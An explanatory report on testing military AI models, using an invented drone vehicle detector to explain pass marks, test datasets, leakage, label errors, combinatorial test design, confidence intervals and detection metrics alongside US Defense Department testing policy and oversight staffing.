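# Testing military AI models for performance, reliability, throughput, confidence calibration and competence

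## What is tested, and where the categories come from

Algorithmic testing means testing a trained AI model by itself, before engineers build it into a larger product. In military use, the model might pick out vehicles in drone video, transcribe intercepted speech or summarise reports for intelligence staff. Testers give it inputs with known answers and measure how often it is right, whether it stays right when conditions change, how fast it works, whether its stated certainty matches its accuracy, and whether it can identify inputs it cannot handle. Defence organisations use these results when deciding whether to put the model into service and with what restrictions.

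A model is one part of an AI-enabled system, which also includes cameras, software, processors and operators, and the whole system needs its own tests. In an invented example, a model finds 90 of every 100 vehicles in stored video from a surveillance drone. In flight, the radio link loses the frames that show 5 percent of the vehicles, and the analyst, who looks only where the model raises an alert, overlooks a fifth of the correct alerts. If these losses are independent, the system finds 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.684 of the vehicles, or about 68 in 100, although the model has not changed. Testers need both results because they could not calculate the system's result from the model test alone, and with only the system's result they would not know whether to retrain the model, repair the radio link or redesign the analyst's screen.

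Model tests are also quick. A computer can process tens of thousands of stored frames overnight, while a day of flying may yield a few passes over some parked trucks. Model tests fit best into what the Pentagon calls developmental testing, which engineers do while still designing and building a system. As the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains, developmental testing checks components and subsystems against technical specifications. Operational testing examines tactics and how a force would use the finished system.

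### The basic vocabulary

A model here is the trained component that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. In older software, a programmer writes the procedure for doing this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes machine learning as letting the model learn a procedure from a large number of examples, with corrections when it gets one wrong. This process, called training, adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters and a language model billions, and most individual parameters have no meaning that an engineer could check.

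Testers therefore have to learn about a model from samples of its behaviour, and these samples generalise badly. An engineer who has tested a bridge with loads of ten and twenty tonnes can infer something about how it will respond to fifteen, because structural theory relates the results. The Pentagon's research and engineering office notes on its page about testing AI that machine learning has no such theory, which makes it hard to interpolate between test points or extrapolate beyond them. A vehicle detector that works in bright sun and at dusk may still fail under overcast skies.

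Training is also partly random. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, requires testers to allow for the possibility that the same training data will produce different models on different runs. A test result applies only to the version tested, so a retrained model needs a new test.

Ground truth is the answer that testers accept as correct for a test input. For the drone model, a person has usually gone through the footage beforehand and drawn a box around every vehicle. That person can make mistakes, so the ground truth can be wrong. Supervised learning trains a model on examples with such answers attached. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to make a sequence of choices towards a goal. The resulting model is much harder to score because there is no known correct output for each input.

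A classifier gives one label to a whole input, such as "truck" for a picture of a truck. A detector has a harder job because it must also locate and count the objects. It can miss a truck, report one that is not there, or draw the box around it in the wrong place. A language model produces text. Many of its tasks, such as summarising a report, may have several acceptable answers, so agreeing on the ground truth takes work of its own.

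Most classifiers and detectors attach a confidence score to each output, often a number between 0 and 1. The software around the model commonly discards outputs that score below a threshold. An analyst sees more real vehicles, but also more false alarms, with a threshold of 0.3 than with one of 0.8. A claim that "the model finds 90 percent of vehicles" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the threshold.

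### The list of August 2022

The five tests come from one slide in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022), a briefing dated 11 August 2022. Jon Elliott was then chief of test and evaluation at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that leads the department's adoption of data and AI. The slide lists the resources of a "T&E Factory", a collection of software tools for "algorithmic testing". The first two items are "Model performance, reliability, and throughput testing" and "Competence, confidence calibration testing". Six more items cover altered input data, adversarial attacks and defences, explainable AI, security scanning of models, bias in datasets, and the analysis of labels.

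Elliott listed these terms on a slide for a talk and did not define them there. The list may be just an inventory of what the tools could do. On his last slide, he asked the audience what metrics testers should use to measure AI performance, so it would be a mistake to read the list as settled doctrine.

The CDAO gave the subject more structure in its *Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Models Framework* of April 2024. Its broad "performance" heading covers correctness, latency (the time from an input's arrival to the model's answer), uncertainty, robustness, drift and more. Most of the 2022 terms have a counterpart in the official documents, though often under another name.

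| Term on the 2022 slide | What it asks of the drone model | Closest official counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How many vehicles does it find, and how many of its reports are right? | Correctness, under "performance" in the 2024 model framework; accuracy, precision and recall in the manual |
| Reliability | Does it go on finding them at dusk, in rain, after a month of flights? | Robustness and drift in the model framework; the word itself appears under systems integration |
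| Throughput | How many frames a second can it process on the drone's own computer? | A term similar to latency in the model framework; "workload" in the manual |
| Confidence calibration | Of the reports it scores at 0.9, are nine in ten correct? | A question under uncertainty in the model framework |
| Competence | Can it tell that a snow-covered vehicle park is unlike anything it learned from? | "Boundary awareness", a neighbouring idea in the 2022 briefing's list of human factors |

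These mismatches can lead a supplier and a buyer to read the same contract differently. If it requires a model to "pass performance testing", the supplier may take this to mean the share of correct answers, while a buyer following the 2024 framework also expects tests of speed and drift. "Workload" is a worse mismatch, because the manual uses it for how much work the system can handle, which is close to throughput, while Elliott uses it for the burden on the operator and lists it with human factors such as inattention and complacency.

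Reliability has more than one official sense too. For whole systems, Elliott defined it as the probability that a system performs correctly during a specific time. The Department of Defense manual treats "reliable" as one of five ethical principles, and the glossary entry covers well-defined uses, testing within those uses, consistent and accurate outputs, and recovery from errors. That principle is too broad to reduce to one number, though a tester can compute Elliott's probability. Elliott's definition needs some adjustment for models, because a model does not wear out as an engine does, and a tester learns little from hours of running if every hour shows the same sunny road. A useful definition has to allow for a stated number of uses or range of conditions, as well as a stated time.

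Competence is the hardest of the five categories to place. The manual's glossary has entries for accuracy, precision and recall, but none for competence, calibration or throughput. One workable definition of competence is the probability that the model's error on a particular input stays within a stated tolerance, whereas performance is an average over a whole test set. The department tells operational testers to examine a related question, whether users can predict and interpret what a system does, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. That tests the user's understanding, however, and users can hardly be expected to notice that the system has left the envelope if the model gives no sign of it.

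### Three meanings of confidence

The word "confidence" causes more trouble than any other in this field, because engineers, statisticians and officials each use it for something different.

To an engineer, "confidence" usually means the model's score. For example, the drone model draws a box around a shape and gives that box a score of 0.90. Calibration testing checks whether that score can be read as a nine-in-ten chance of being correct.

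In statistics, a confidence level describes the method used to estimate a model's performance. Suppose the model found 450 of 500 vehicles. Its estimated recall, the share of real vehicles that it finds, is 0.90, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.92, provided that the 500 vehicles are independent examples and not the same truck in consecutive frames. The 95 percent means that if testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true recall. It gives no information about any single box, and the interval would be the same if the model produced no confidence scores.

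Officials use "confidence" in a third sense. Elliott wrote the CDAO's version as an equation, "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence". He said the office's assurance work aims to give stakeholders, including commanders, regulators, taxpayers and allies, justified confidence that a system can meet its requirements and support the mission ethically. This confidence is people's judgement about a whole system. It can't be calculated from a formula, though scores and intervals can be part of the evidence.

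A supplier who offers "95 percent confidence" may mean a confidence score, a confidence interval or a subjective impression of the product, so the buyer should ask which.

### Which documents bind, and which advise

The 2024 model framework is advice, one of four frameworks that the CDAO (2024) announced that May. The other three deal with human users, systems integration and operations. Elliott had described such frameworks as guidance that would let testers without AI expertise make a reasonable first attempt at a test plan. In July 2026, the CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still offered all four as resources.

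DoD Manual 5000.101, in force from 9 December 2024, sets requirements for every component of the department in operational testing and in live fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality. Its rules on testing a model alone are weak. Testing of the AI model "may include" tests of it as a standalone component, but testing of the model as integrated with the system "must include" a long list of items, among them the effects of compressing or converting the model to run on other hardware. Programmes must also include model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall in their test strategy, and withhold an independent test set from the developers. A programme could satisfy these rules without measuring calibration.

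Despite its broad title, the manual as issued does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The department promised to update it when test procedures for these types mature. The manual covers the drone detector but not a language model that summarises intelligence reports, though the reasons for testing the language model are at least as good. The developmental guidebook of February 2025, which advises government test teams but imposes no duties, also left generative AI and a fuller account of reinforcement learning to later releases. The department intended to revise both documents, so a team planning a test in late 2026 should check the current editions.

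Those gaps have become more awkward as the department's use of AI has spread. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, puts the number of AI use cases across the department at 378 as of February. The cases GAO examined included automatic target recognition, similar to the drone example, and agentic AI, which usually means a language model that can take actions through other software.

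The U.S. Congress has meanwhile ordered a common standard in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-functional team under the head of the CDAO by 1 June 2026. The team must complete a standardised assessment framework by 1 June 2027, with performance standards, testing procedures and validation periods for models. It must also set assessment levels according to the risk of each use. The secretary has until 1 January 2028 to assess all "major" AI systems.

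Congress did not define "performance" in the section, so the team will have to settle what the 2022 slide left open. The definition of a major system will also exclude some models that matter. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department a year and affect an information system that is rated high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. A vehicle detector used by sixty analysts would not meet the first condition, whatever the consequences of its alerts, so the duty to assess would not cover it, although the team's guidelines for evaluating future models might.

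### Who is left to check

Rules on testing depend on people who can read a test plan and object to it. For operational testing, this is the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office issued the manual and approves exceptions to it for programmes on an oversight list. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian posts that total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Press accounts give different figures for the staff before the cut. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports 94 employees, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 positions, 106 of them filled. Both report that 30 civilians were to remain.

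The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programmes had ended or merged. Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, or had some in fields they did not know, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls had grown. GAO did not count failures in the field. Former officials who spoke to Defense One in 2025 thought that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. For an AI model, the cuts will most likely increase reliance on tests by the developer and the military service that wants the product, with fewer outsiders to ask how they built the test set.

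The CDAO is also short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring that had moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The department's responsible AI tenets encourage such monitoring, but they come from a 2021 memo, which the GAO official who directed the review noted is not a department instruction.

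The British Ministry of Defence put its requirements into a single directive on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part appeared in November 2024. The directive covers the development and assurance of AI across the ministry, whereas the American manual covers only operational and live fire testing. Reliability is again one of five ethical principles, and the British wording requires a system's owners to be able to demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

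## Setting pass marks and building the test set

The vehicle detector from the earlier examples runs on a computer aboard a small surveillance drone with a colour camera and an infrared camera. When the model detects a car or truck, it draws a box around the vehicle, and the surrounding software alerts an analyst on the ground, who looks at the picture and decides whether to report the vehicle. The detector and all its numbers are invented, but real military systems do similar work. GAO describes Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, as a tool that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

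### From a mission need to a pass mark

Testers can't test a mission need such as "warn us about vehicles in the valley" until it has a measure, a pass mark, a set of conditions and a named piece of hardware. Arithmetic gives the minimum for the pass mark. Suppose the commander needs the whole system to find at least 60 of every 100 vehicles. The radio link delivers 95 percent of alerts and the analyst acts on 80 percent of the correct ones, as in the earlier calculation, so the model must find at least 0.60 ÷ (0.95 × 0.80) = 0.79 of the vehicles. The programme office sets the pass mark at 0.85 to allow for conditions that the test will miss.

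The limit on false alerts depends on how much time the analyst has to check them. Each alert takes her 30 seconds, and she can spend half of each hour checking, so she can handle 60 alerts an hour. If up to 40 vehicles an hour cross the area, she has time to check 20 false alerts an hour.

The requirement also has to define what counts as finding a vehicle. A truck that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames of video, but the analyst needs only one alert, early enough to look at the truck before it leaves view. The programme therefore counts a vehicle as found if the model draws a box around it within two seconds after it enters the picture.

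| Category | Pass mark | Conditions | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Finds at least 85 percent of vehicles, with at most 20 false alerts an hour | Agreed mix of weather, terrain, altitude and camera; score threshold fixed at 0.5 | Workstation, with a sample repeated on the drone's computer |
| Reliability | At least a 95 percent chance of finishing a four-hour flight with no crash and no hour in which recall falls below 75 percent | Recorded flights from every listed weather and terrain | Drone's computer |
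| Throughput | 10 frames a second, with 99 percent of answers inside half a second | Four hours of continuous video at 45°C | Drone's computer |
| Confidence calibration | Average gap of at most 5 percentage points between stated confidence and observed accuracy | Same footage as the performance test | Same as for performance |
| Competence | Warns on at least 80 percent of clips from unfamiliar settings and on at most 5 percent of familiar ones | Independent test set, with the unfamiliar clips marked beforehand | Same as for performance |

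Hardware has its own column because a workstation may process video several times faster than the drone's computer. Compressing the model to fit the drone's computer can also change its accuracy, so testers repeat a sample of the tests there.

The Department of Defense guidebook advises against requiring a detector to meet standards such as "as good as an analyst" because they leave too much open. The analyst could be the best in the unit or an average one, and the comparison could concern typical results or the worst ones. The standard also depends on whether the analyst is in the first or eighth hour of a shift.

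If the programme sets the pass mark after seeing the results, people will soon use a score of 83 percent to argue for a mark of 80. But the guidebook also warns that fixing evaluation criteria too early can hamper development, because developers usually train several models before they find a satisfactory one. One compromise is to put the mission figure, 60 vehicles in 100, in the contract and set the model's own marks just before the independent test. Suppliers will probably charge for the uncertainty about those later marks.

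The guidebook's chapter on requirements refers throughout to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Pentagon's former process for approving them. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced it on 15 January 2026. A programme can no longer simply copy the guidebook's list of mandatory parameters, but the guidebook's advice on making requirements testable doesn't depend on the old process.

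Pass marks are harder to set for language models because they do many tasks. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reports on a notice from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The notice asked companies for a system that could test any supplier's model, and for benchmarks that break complex capabilities into smaller measurable tasks and establish what a good score is. The request suggests that the department probably has no settled method for this. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* adds that the benchmarks should use openly available models to establish fair baselines. A baseline helps to show how hard a task is, but the pass mark still has to be based on what the mission requires. For example, if an open model invents a place name in 10 of 100 report summaries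 and the supplier's model does so in 5, the supplier's model makes half as many errors, but 5 may still be too many for an intelligence officer who has no time to check.

### The four datasets

The Department of Defense manual divides the data for a model into four sets. The developer uses the first two to build the model.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model's parameters; the manual forbids its use to evaluate operational performance | Developer, with access for the testers |
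| Validation | Checking how learning is going and tuning the settings that control it | Developer, with access for the testers |
| Test | Measuring the capabilities and limits of the finished model | Developer and testers |
| Independent test | Measuring the model on data that share no item with the other three sets | Test organisations, which withhold it from the developer |

Developers need more than one held-out set unless they use it only once. They use held-out data to choose between versions of a model, and each choice favours the version that happened to suit those data. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that would all find 85 percent of vehicles in the long run, and measures each on the same 200 vehicles. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. If the versions made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 90 percent on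 average. Versions of one model tend to miss the same vehicles, so the overestimate is smaller in practice, but the chosen version still looks better than it is. The same bias builds up more slowly in scores on the shared test set.

The guidebook describes a common practice in which developers set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing and may reserve part of that for outside testers. This takes little effort, but if the developer never filmed in winter, the reserved data won't include winter footage either. The manual sets a stricter standard, under which the independent set should draw on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, represent operations, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It should reflect the training and validation data while also containing out-of-distribution examples, meaning inputs unlike those data.

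Testers need both familiar and unfamiliar footage. Familiar footage shows whether the developer's result holds up on fresh examples of the same sort. Unfamiliar footage, perhaps from a snowfield or of a truck that entered service last year, shows how much performance the model loses in conditions it wasn't trained on. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle recogniser, which may need to adapt as manufacturers introduce new vehicles. The guidebook warns that if the test data are too similar to the training data, the result won't apply to new conditions, and if they are too different, the model may fail in a way that teaches the testers very little.

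The proportions can decide the result. Say the detector finds 94 percent of vehicles in familiar footage and 60 percent in unfamiliar footage. A set with 10 percent unfamiliar vehicles gives a combined score of 90.6 percent, and one with 30 percent gives 83.8. The same model passes the 85 percent mark on one set and misses it on the other. Testers should therefore fix the mix in advance and report the two scores separately. (Whether the model can detect that an input is unfamiliar is a matter for competence testing.)

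Testers must see the training data to know which test cases differ from it. The manual requires the programme manager to give them access, and to set up a "trusted agent" with the test organisations to help build and maintain the test data. Contracts can limit this access. The guidebook notes that the standard wording on "data" may leave out the training, validation and test sets, and that "software" may leave out the trained model. Suppliers may also treat their synthetic data as valuable intellectual property. A programme that discovers these limits after signing may have to pay again, or test without knowing what data the model was trained on.

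Smith and colleagues recommend an assessment team that is separate from the developers and the mission's owners, partly to protect its members from career retribution. They also want the team to compare the training and evaluation data with samples from the place where the model will work. For the drone, that could mean a few hours of recent video from the valley, even if nobody has time to label it all.

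The manual provides for the independent set to grow, and planning documents should define how. Growth makes scores harder to compare over time, so it helps to test every version of the model on the same fixed core. If testers give the developer the frames the model missed so it can be fixed, those frames become development data and the testers have to replace them.

There may be little time for this work. According to the War on the Rocks commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a January 2026 strategy calls for the Pentagon to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The commentary argues that compressed evaluation defeats its own purpose because operators will not trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped. Nobody is likely to film, label and check a good independent test set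 in 30 days, so a department that wants to adopt models that quickly needs test sets ready before the models arrive.

### Leakage, wrong labels and synthetic data

Leakage happens when information from the test data gets into development, so the model is in effect tested on things it has already seen. This can easily happen by accident with video. If a developer shuffles all the frames and puts four-fifths in the training set, frame 101 of a clip may land there and frame 102 in the test set. The frames are different, so the split arguably satisfies the manual's rule against a "common instance", but they show the same truck on the same bend a thirtieth of a second apart.

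Suppose 300 of 1,000 test vehicles come from clips that also supplied training frames. The model finds 99 percent of those and 82 percent of the other 700. Its score is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.871, a pass, although it finds only 82 percent of vehicles that weren't in its training data. Splitting the data by flight prevents this leak. Splitting it by place and vehicle is stricter and better, because two flights on successive days may film the same parked trucks.

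Data preparation can also cause leakage. The guidebook lists the usual steps as cleaning, transforming, normalising, augmenting and then partitioning. Augmenting can mean making altered copies of real images or filling gaps with averages from the complete records. If a team augments before partitioning, an image of a truck may end up in the training set and its mirrored copy in the test set. It is safer to partition first and augment only the training set.

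Developers of language models train them on so much text that they may not know whether a published test question was in it. ExecutiveGov reports that the Defense Innovation Unit's notice asked for benchmarks that resist gaming. Questions that testers write themselves and keep private are a good start, though they need replacing if the supplier can log them during a test.

Wrong labels can push a score in either direction. Suppose annotators have labelled 1,000 objects as vehicles, but 40 of them are sheds. A model finds 912 of the 960 real vehicles, which is 95 percent, and correctly ignores the sheds. The test counts the sheds as 40 extra misses and reports 91.2 percent. A perfect model would score 96 percent on these labels, so a model could meet a pass mark of 97 percent only by identifying some sheds as vehicles.

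Errors that the model shares with the annotators are more dangerous. If the annotators overlooked 100 vehicles under camouflage nets, and the developer trained the model on labels from the same team, the model will probably overlook such vehicles too. Its score is then 900 out of 1,000, or 90 percent, when it actually found 900 out of 1,100, or 82 percent. A second team that labels a sample independently will catch only some of these errors, because it has to work from the same pictures. For part of the set, testers can do better by placing vehicles on a range and recording their locations by satellite positioning, so that the ground truth doesn't depend on anyone spotting them in the pictures.

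Synthetic data are items that do not come directly from the real world, such as computer-generated scenes or altered photographs. The manual allows them in the independent set, and they may be the only practical source of rare or dangerous scenes. They are difficult to use well because, as the Department of Defense guidebook explains, a model learns correlations in its data, and neither developers nor operators usually know in advance which ones will matter. For example, a graphics program may give every truck a slightly sharp outline. A detector trained on its images can learn to look for the outline and then score too high on a test made with the same program. A detector trained only on real video may instead miss the artificial trucks because they look wrong, and score too low.

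The guidebook suggests comparing real and synthetic data with principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways items in a dataset vary. A large difference points to a flaw in the synthetic data, but a small one doesn't prove that the data are good, since the detector may rely on a detail too slight to appear among the main components. The manual requires test plans to define which data are real and which are synthetic. Testers should also report the scores for each separately. If the detector finds 98 percent of synthetic vehicles and 76 percent of real ones, an equal mixture gives 87 percent, which would meet the mark but hide the lower score on real vehicles.

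### Choosing the conditions

Weather, terrain, altitude and camera all affect how a vehicle looks from the air. Three kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, three altitudes and two cameras give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, and adding time of day or season soon makes too many to fly. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests. The manual defines its aim as systematically testing all possible interactions of the inputs, but in practice testers usually cover only every combination of values for any two or three factors. In this example, nine of the 54 combinations are enough to include every pair of values.

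| Test | Weather | Terrain | Altitude | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Desert | 1,000 m | Colour |
| 2 | Clear | Woodland | 2,000 m | Infrared |
| 3 | Clear | Town | 3,000 m | Infrared |
| 4 | Rain | Desert | 2,000 m | Infrared |
| 5 | Rain | Woodland | 3,000 m | Colour |
| 6 | Rain | Town | 1,000 m | Infrared |
| 7 | Haze | Desert | 3,000 m | Infrared |
| 8 | Haze | Woodland | 1,000 m | Colour |
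| 9 | Haze | Town | 2,000 m | Colour |

Any two settings from different columns appear together in at least one row. Test 7 will therefore reveal whether the infrared camera is useless in haze, but all nine tests will miss a failure that occurs only when rain, woodland and an altitude of 1,000 metres are combined. Testers could cover every combination of three factors with 27 tests, still half of the full list.

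Testers can use the same kind of list to compare datasets by recording which combinations occur in the training footage and which in the test footage. Combinations found only in the test footage are new to the model. The guidebook mentions this measure, called set difference combinatorial coverage, as a research topic. It gives no established metric for whether test data match the place where the force will use the model, and expects testers to rely heavily on expert judgement at first.

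A test set that mirrors normal operations isn't always the best one. If haze affects 3 percent of flights, a representative sample of 200 vehicles contains about six in haze, too few to measure performance in haze reliably. The guidebook points out that representativeness can be counterproductive when a mission depends on rare events. Testers can instead collect a larger share of vehicles in haze, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in operations. With recall of 70 percent in haze and 92 percent otherwise, the expected operational average is 0.03 × 70 + 0.97 × 92 = 91.3 percent. The report should still give the 70 percent figure, because a commander planning a flight in haze needs it.

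So far the plan assumes that results between the tested altitudes resemble the results at them. Suppose recall is 93 percent at 1,000 metres, 91 at 2,000 and 89 at 3,000. A straight line between the first two points gives 92 percent at 1,500. Such estimates work for the bridge mentioned earlier, but a detector could find only 60 percent of vehicles between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, perhaps because cars seen from that height are about the size of the blocks that video compression leaves in the picture. Evenly spaced tests can miss such a drop. Testing every 250 metres would catch this one, at 1,500, but would miss a drop between 1,300 and 1,450 metres, and finer spacing across four factors multiplies the number of tests.

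The guidebook says that standard experimental designs, and covering arrays like the nine-row table, may therefore fail to capture how a machine-learning model behaves. Designs that interpolate between test points tend to make the model seem more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends test points that are closer together and cover a wider range, along with searches for failure in which each result determines the next test. For example, if recall dips slightly at 1,250 metres, the next test is at 1,300. These searches need thousands of trials, so the available tools are designed to run on a simulator that has already been checked and approved for the purpose. Results from the searches should be reported separately as worst cases. Averaging them into the recall figure would make it meaningless, because the search selects inputs for being hard.

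### How many vehicles are enough

A test on 100 vehicles gives only an estimate of recall, and the Wilson interval is a good way to express the uncertainty. For an observed share p from n independent vehicles, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If the model finds 90 of 100 vehicles, the formula gives 0.885 ± 0.060, or 82.6 to 94.5 percent. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 84.1 to 95.9 percent. It breaks down at the extremes, where a model that finds 20 of 20 vehicles gets an interval of zero width, as if 20 vehicles had settled the matter.

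| Vehicles found | 95 percent Wilson interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 82.6 to 94.5 percent |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1 to 93.4 percent |
| 360 of 400 | 86.7 to 92.6 percent |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88.0 to 91.7 percent |

The pass mark therefore needs a rule for uncertainty. If the programme requires the lower end of the interval to reach 85 percent, finding 90 of 100 vehicles fails and finding 180 of 200 narrowly passes. On a 200-vehicle test, a model with a true recall of 85 percent would pass less than 3 percent of the time, which protects the buyer. But a model with a true recall of 90 percent would pass only slightly more than half the time. For about a 95 percent chance of passing, a supplier needs a model with a true recall of about 93 percent, or a larger test.

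High pass marks require many more test vehicles. To put the lower end of the interval at 99.9 percent, the model would have to find more than 3,800 independent vehicles without a miss (failure-free tests are discussed further under reliability). Setting separate marks for separate conditions also increases the number needed. If testers spread 200 vehicles over the nine tests in the table, each gets about 22, and finding 20 of 22 gives an interval from 72 to 97 percent. Applying the 200-vehicle test to every row would take about 1,800 vehicles.

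These calculations all assume independent vehicles, but video frames are far from independent. Suppose a supplier tests the model on 100 clips of 300 frames each, with one vehicle in each frame, and reports that it found the vehicle in 27,000 of the 30,000 frames. Treating the frames as independent gives an interval of 89.7 to 90.3 percent, which is too narrow because a model that finds a truck in one frame will usually find it in the next.

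Statisticians measure this with the within-clip correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if the result in one frame gives no information about the others in its clip, and 1 if all frames in a clip have the same result. For N frames in clips of m frames each, the equivalent number of independent frames is N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With m = 300 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 299 × 0.5 = 150.5, so the 30,000 frames carry about as much information as 199 independent ones. The interval that accounts for this correlation is about 85.0 to 93.4 percent, about twelve times as wide as the supplier's.

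Longer clips hardly help, so a test budget is usually better spent on more flights than on more minutes of each flight. If the testers doubled each clip to 600 frames and the correlation stayed the same, they would have to label 60,000 frames and would have the equivalent of 200 independent frames. If they instead took 200 clips of 150 frames, they would label the original 30,000 and have the equivalent of 397 independent frames.

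Testers can estimate ρ from the results, or avoid the formula by repeatedly drawing whole clips at random, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies. Both methods assume that the clips are independent. If all 100 came from five flights over the same road, with the same few trucks, even 199 would be too high.

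## How to test performance

Testers run the model on the test set and compare each output with the ground truth. The simplest case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a still image contains a vehicle. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain a vehicle, and the model reports one in 90 of those 100 and in 198 of the other 9,900.

| | Model reports a vehicle | Model reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN), or misses |
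| No vehicle | 198 false positives (FP), or false alarms | 9,702 true negatives (TN) |

The usual metrics all come from these four counts.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are correct | (TP + TN) ÷ all images | 97.9 percent |
| Precision | Share of positive reports that are correct | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 31 percent |
| Recall | Share of real positives that the model finds | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 90 percent |
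| False alarm rate | Share of empty images that set off a report | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 2 percent |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.46 |

Accuracy can be misleading when targets are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images show a vehicle, a program that answers "no vehicle" every time is 99 percent accurate, which beats a model with an accuracy of 97.9 percent that finds 90 of the vehicles. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless. A model is more accurate than the constant "no" only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, which means a precision above 50 percent. When targets are rare, a useful model may fall well short of that. If the model flags 288 images, including the 90 with vehicles,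 it saves an analyst most of the work of checking all 10,000.

Precision also depends on how common the targets are. If half of the 10,000 images contained vehicles, the same model would make 4,500 true reports and 100 false ones, for a precision of 98 percent. If only ten images did, its precision would be about 4 percent. A supplier who tests on images with many vehicles will therefore report a higher precision than the model will achieve where vehicles are rare. Testers can calculate the precision for any share of images with vehicles as Rπ ÷ (Rπ + F(1 − π)), where R is the recall, F is the false alarm rate and π is that share.

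Some writers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, which here is 69 percent instead of 2 percent, so a contract should give the formula. For video, the number of false alarms per hour is more useful than either rate. At ten frames a second, the drone's model processes 36,000 frames an hour, and a 2 percent rate on empty frames could produce about 720 false alarms. The analyst's limit of 20 an hour is less than 0.06 percent of frames.

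Testers often plot recall against the false alarm rate at every score threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen vehicle image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen empty one. Both the curve and the area can make a model that looks for rare targets seem better than it is. If 1 percent of images contain a vehicle, a model with 90 percent recall and a 2 percent false alarm rate is near the ideal corner of the plot, but more than two-thirds of its alarms are false. A plot of precision against recall shows this high share of false alarms.

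### Matching boxes to vehicles

A detector draws boxes around vehicles, so testers need a rule for deciding when a box counts as a detection. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a truck is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the model's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the overlap is 0.6, which passes the common minimum of 0.5. If the model's box is also five pixels too low, the overlap drops to 450 ÷ 1,150, or 0.39, and the box fails. The test then counts the box as a false positive and the truck as a miss, although an analyst would have seen the truck at once.

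This rule is strictest for small objects. From high altitude the same truck may measure 8 pixels by 4, and a box that is two pixels too far right and one too low has an overlap of 0.39. The same error on the larger truck would give 0.82. A minimum of 0.3 may be enough if the box only draws an analyst's attention, but a system that calculates coordinates from the box needs a higher one.

To score a whole test, software sorts the boxes by confidence score, highest first. It then matches each box in turn to the unmatched vehicle that the box overlaps most, provided the overlap reaches the minimum. Unmatched boxes, including a second box on the same truck, are false positives, and unmatched vehicles are misses.

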